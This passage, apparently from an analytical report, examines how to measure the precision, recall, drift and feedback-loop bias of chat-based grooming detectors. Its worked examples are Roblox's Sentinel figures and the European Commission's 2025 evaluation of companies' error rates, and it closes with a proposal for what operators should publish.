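The platform then runs a limited trial to test the whole process, including actions and appeals. If the trial covers 5% of the million daily conversations, moderators will receive about 240 alerts a day, enough work for seven people. In the earlier example, the full system acted against about 12 innocent people a day even after second reviews. At 5% of that rate, a month's trial would produce about 18 wrongful actions, enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. The platform should decide beforehand what would make it stop the trial, such as a queue that delays urgent alerts or too many successful appeals.

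It should also assign whole groups of friends to the trial, so that fewer conversations are between someone in the trial and someone outside it. Comparing the two populations may show whether moderators stop offenders sooner, but a month's trial will rarely include enough cases to show whether fewer children are abused. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* acknowledges that the impact of safeguards that prevent abuse is "inherently difficult to measure".

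Launching a safety measure everywhere at once makes its effect even harder to measure, because it leaves no group without the measure for comparison. Since January 2026, Roblox has required users worldwide to pass a facial age check before they chat. In its response to Ofcom, Roblox points out that nobody can avoid the check by using a VPN to appear to be in another country. The company said it was still assessing the checks' overall effect.

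### Checking for drift, gaps and feedback loops

A detector can get worse without anyone changing it, because slang changes and offenders adapt to what they think a platform looks for. The platform should therefore keep testing it on recent confirmed cases that its developers didn't use in training, and keep those test cases private.

The share of user-reported cases that the software had already flagged is a better measure of drift than the number of alerts. Alerts may fall because fewer adults are grooming children or because the software recognises fewer of those who are. With 50 user-reported cases a month, a fall in the share from 60% to 45% from one month to the next could easily be chance, but the same fall from one three-month period to the next is unlikely to be.

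New safety rules can also cause drift. Roblox now lets 13- to 15-year-olds chat only with users aged 9 to 17 and with trusted friends. An adult who still reaches them is now more likely to be a trusted friend or someone whose age the age check got wrong. Grooming examples from before the change may therefore be less like current ones. The base rate may also have changed, so the platform would need to recalibrate its scores.

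Average results can hide failures in particular languages. Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2025) gives 98% recall for its personal-information classifier, but that figure covers only English, and people chat on the platform in dozens of languages. If 1% of the million conversations are in one language and grooming is equally common there, that language has about one case a day. Even a search that missed nothing would take more than three months to collect 100 cases. For such languages, a platform may have to pool data with other companies or rely more on native-speaking moderators. Volunteers could help it measure false alerts among groups that it can't identify from messages, such as LGBT teenagers.

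Retraining on moderators' decisions, as Roblox does with Sentinel, can make gaps in detection permanent. Suppose there are 50 cases a day of each of two kinds of grooming, and the software finds 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second. Moderators confirm 45 of the first and 15 of the second. If developers retrain on these cases, only a quarter of their examples will be of the second kind, although it makes up half of all grooming. If they also test the software on new cases with the same three-to-one mix, they will measure 75% recall, when the true recall is 60%.

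Training and test data should include cases from random samples, children's reports and police investigations. A second moderator should check some dismissed alerts before developers use them as examples of innocent chat. Running the old version beside the retrained one for a few weeks will show which cases the old version catches and the new one misses.

### What Roblox's figures show

Roblox's announcement of Sentinel gave three main figures: about 1,200 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, 35% of detected cases found proactively, and 6.1 billion chat messages a day.

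These figures show that Sentinel works at a very large scale and finds cases that trained analysts consider worth reporting, many of them before any user complains. That is an achievement when the behaviour is so rare. But so few reports from so many messages could mean that grooming is extremely rare on Roblox, that Sentinel misses most of it, or both.

The announcement doesn't give the number of alerts, so nobody outside the company can calculate precision. If analysts read 2,400 alerts to produce the 1,200 reports, half the alerts led to a report. If they read 120,000, only 1% did.

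The 35% is a share of the cases Roblox detected, so it doesn't measure recall either. If Roblox detected 100 of 1,000 cases and Sentinel found 35 of those, Sentinel's recall would be 3.5%. The announcement also doesn't define a "case". If each Sentinel case had led to one report, the 1,200 reports would imply only about 3,400 detected cases in total. Roblox filed 65,381 reports with NCMEC in 2025, so the 35% probably refers to a narrower group of cases.

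The later figures are higher, but they count different things.

| Period or date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 35% | Detected cases that came from Sentinel's proactive approach |
| April 2026 | 75% | Reports to NCMEC that began with any of Roblox's algorithms and no user report |
| Year to 7 August 2026 | Nearly 70% | Detected child-endangerment cases that Sentinel identified early |

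The April figure comes from Matt Kaufman, the company's safety chief, in an S&P Global article, and the August figure comes from PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. The rise from 35% to nearly 70% probably reflects wider or better use of Sentinel, since Roblox's total reports were also growing. But the share would rise just as much if Sentinel kept finding 35 cases while the number found by other methods fell from 65 to 15.

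People also disagree about what the growth in reports means. US senators Hawley and Durbin (2026) cited the 65,381 reports, more than double the 2024 total, when they opened an investigation into child safety on Roblox. The company attributes the increase to its efforts to improve its systems, according to PC Gamer's *US Senate launches investigation into Roblox*. The increase could reflect more cases or better detection, and the total alone can't show which. To find out, Roblox would have to estimate how many cases it misses and show whether that number is falling.

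The number of reports sent to NCMEC doesn't measure outcomes for children either. NCMEC criticised Roblox for failing to identify the child victim in reports about chats, and when the two organisations reviewed examples together, some people listed as victims appeared to be bystanders. Roblox has since significantly improved this, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Other companies' reports had worse problems. Police found that more than 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on were not actionable. They may comment more often on bad reports than good ones, so the share for all of Snapchat's reports could be lower.

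Roblox's announcements about Sentinel give neither its detection rate nor its false-positive rate. The company publishes error rates for other tools, so it evidently sees no general danger in releasing such figures. Its latest voice classifier, for example, finds 61% of violations at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Outside checks are valuable because they don't depend on a company's choice of statistics. In August 2026, Australia's regulator found that adults could still contact children on Roblox, despite years of promises to prevent it (Moon, 2026, *Roblox vows to make changes*). The finding shows that Roblox's safeguards other than Sentinel had left children exposed, but it doesn't measure Sentinel's recall.

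### The European Commission's 2025 evaluation

The EU's temporary exemption for voluntary scanning required companies to report their error rates. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers five companies in 2023 and 2024. Four of them, including Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, gave a rate, but they didn't all measure the same thing, so the rates can't all be compared directly.

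| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that human reviewers didn't confirm as CSAM, as a share of all matches |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions reversed, as a share of appeals |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored or account actions reversed, as a share of all items acted on |
| Microsoft | None | None | It said it had too little data |
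| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action |

LinkedIn's error rate of zero is invalid because it divides zero reversals by zero appeals. Meta's method counts every decision that nobody appealed as correct. In 2023, users appealed Meta's action on about 254,500 items, and Meta reversed its decision on 11,600 of them. That is 0.32% of all the items Meta acted on, but 4.6% of those that users appealed. Neither percentage measures how many of the unexamined decisions were wrong.

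Yubo was the only one of the five to report detecting grooming. The European Commission states that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 cases the app's software flagged as grooming. The Commission calls this figure accuracy, but it is precision, which doesn't measure how many cases the software missed. The evaluation then cites research in which grooming detectors reached 92% accuracy in the usual sense, a figure that can't be compared with Yubo's 87%.

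Yubo's precision is far above the 2% in the SCoRL example. If grooming were equally rare on Yubo, even a system with SCoRL's recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0015% to reach that precision, more than 300 times lower than SCoRL's. Yubo may send moderators only the clearest cases, and grooming may be more common in the conversations it checks. Moderators may also have acted against behaviour that fell short of grooming. Yubo's figures don't show which explanation is right.

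They also cover very little of the grooming that companies report. NCMEC's grooming reports about the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. Yubo identified 3,742 cases of solicitation in 2024, which would be less than 4% of that year's reports even if it reported them all. The evaluation gives no grooming error rate for the companies that made the other reports.

The evidence on outcomes is just as limited. EU countries recorded 22,473 child victims in 2024, but 19,344 of them were in Germany, whose figures include abuse with no connection to the internet. Austria counted only the six children it identified through NCMEC reports. The Commission could not establish a clear link between companies' reports and convictions, and only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their conviction figures came solely from NCMEC reports.

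The Commission concluded that the data on proportionality were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer", but also that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". It argued that scanning had helped identify many victims and remove millions of images, and that a minimum number of rescues would not be an appropriate test because abuse harms each child so severely.

Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, calls this an argument from ignorance. He argues that lawmakers who restrict a fundamental right must prove that the restriction is necessary, and that missing data is not proof. He also points out that companies did not report whether they had used the least intrusive technology.

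Breyer is right about the burden of proof, and his criticism is strongest for grooming, where the evaluation has error figures from only one small company. But he is wrong to argue that the software must be less accurate than the error rates suggest because they leave out human review. The Commission leaves it out so that the rates describe the software alone, and review should make the final decisions more accurate than those rates imply. The Commission's case is much stronger for known images, which hash matching identifies with few errors, than for grooming, so the two should be judged separately.

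### What an operator should publish

The European Commission had already designed a standard form that would fix some of these problems, but the companies didn't use it, arguing that it arrived too late in the reporting period. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024), which sets out the form, defines the error rate for grooming as the share of flagged accounts that human reviewers clear. The form also covers the number of flagged accounts, suspensions, complaints and restored accounts.

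The form has no field for missed cases, so a company could report a low error rate by flagging only the most obvious offenders. It also combines accounts suspected of grooming with the accounts of children they may be targeting, so one false alert can count as two errors. A more useful disclosure would include missed cases, count the two kinds of account separately, and give separate results for the main languages and age groups.

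| What to publish | What outsiders could judge |
|---|---|
| Conversations and users monitored | How many people the system affects |
| Alerts, and the share that moderators confirm as grooming | Precision, and how many innocent conversations strangers read |
| Estimated missed cases, with the method, sample size and range | Recall, and how uncertain it is |
| Share of user-reported and police cases that the system had already flagged | Recall on cases that the software didn't choose |
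| Time from first message to alert, and from alert to review | Whether help comes early enough |
| Warnings, pauses, bans and reports, with appeals and reversals | How often innocent people suffer consequences |
| Reports that police could use, could not use or never answered | Whether reports lead to useful investigations |
| Dates of changes to the software, threshold or definitions | Whether figures from different years are comparable |

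Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. In the public version of its response to Ofcom, Roblox removed technical information that offenders could use to get around its controls. Overall precision and recall give an offender little help, but results for particular tactics could reveal the system's weak points. An operator can give those results to a regulator or an independent auditor instead. The regulator or auditor should also reread a random sample of alerts, because a company can inflate its reported precision by defining "confirmed" loosely.

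With even a few of these figures, outsiders could estimate how much grooming takes place on a platform and how much its software misses. Suppose an operator reports that it monitored 30 million conversations in a month, raised 144,900 alerts and confirmed 1,800 as grooming, and that its software had already flagged 30 of 50 cases that users reported. Precision is 1.2%, and recall is about 60% if the reported cases are typical. The platform would have had about 3,000 grooming cases that month, or between 2,500 and 3,900 allowing for chance, and its software would have missed roughly 1,200 of them.
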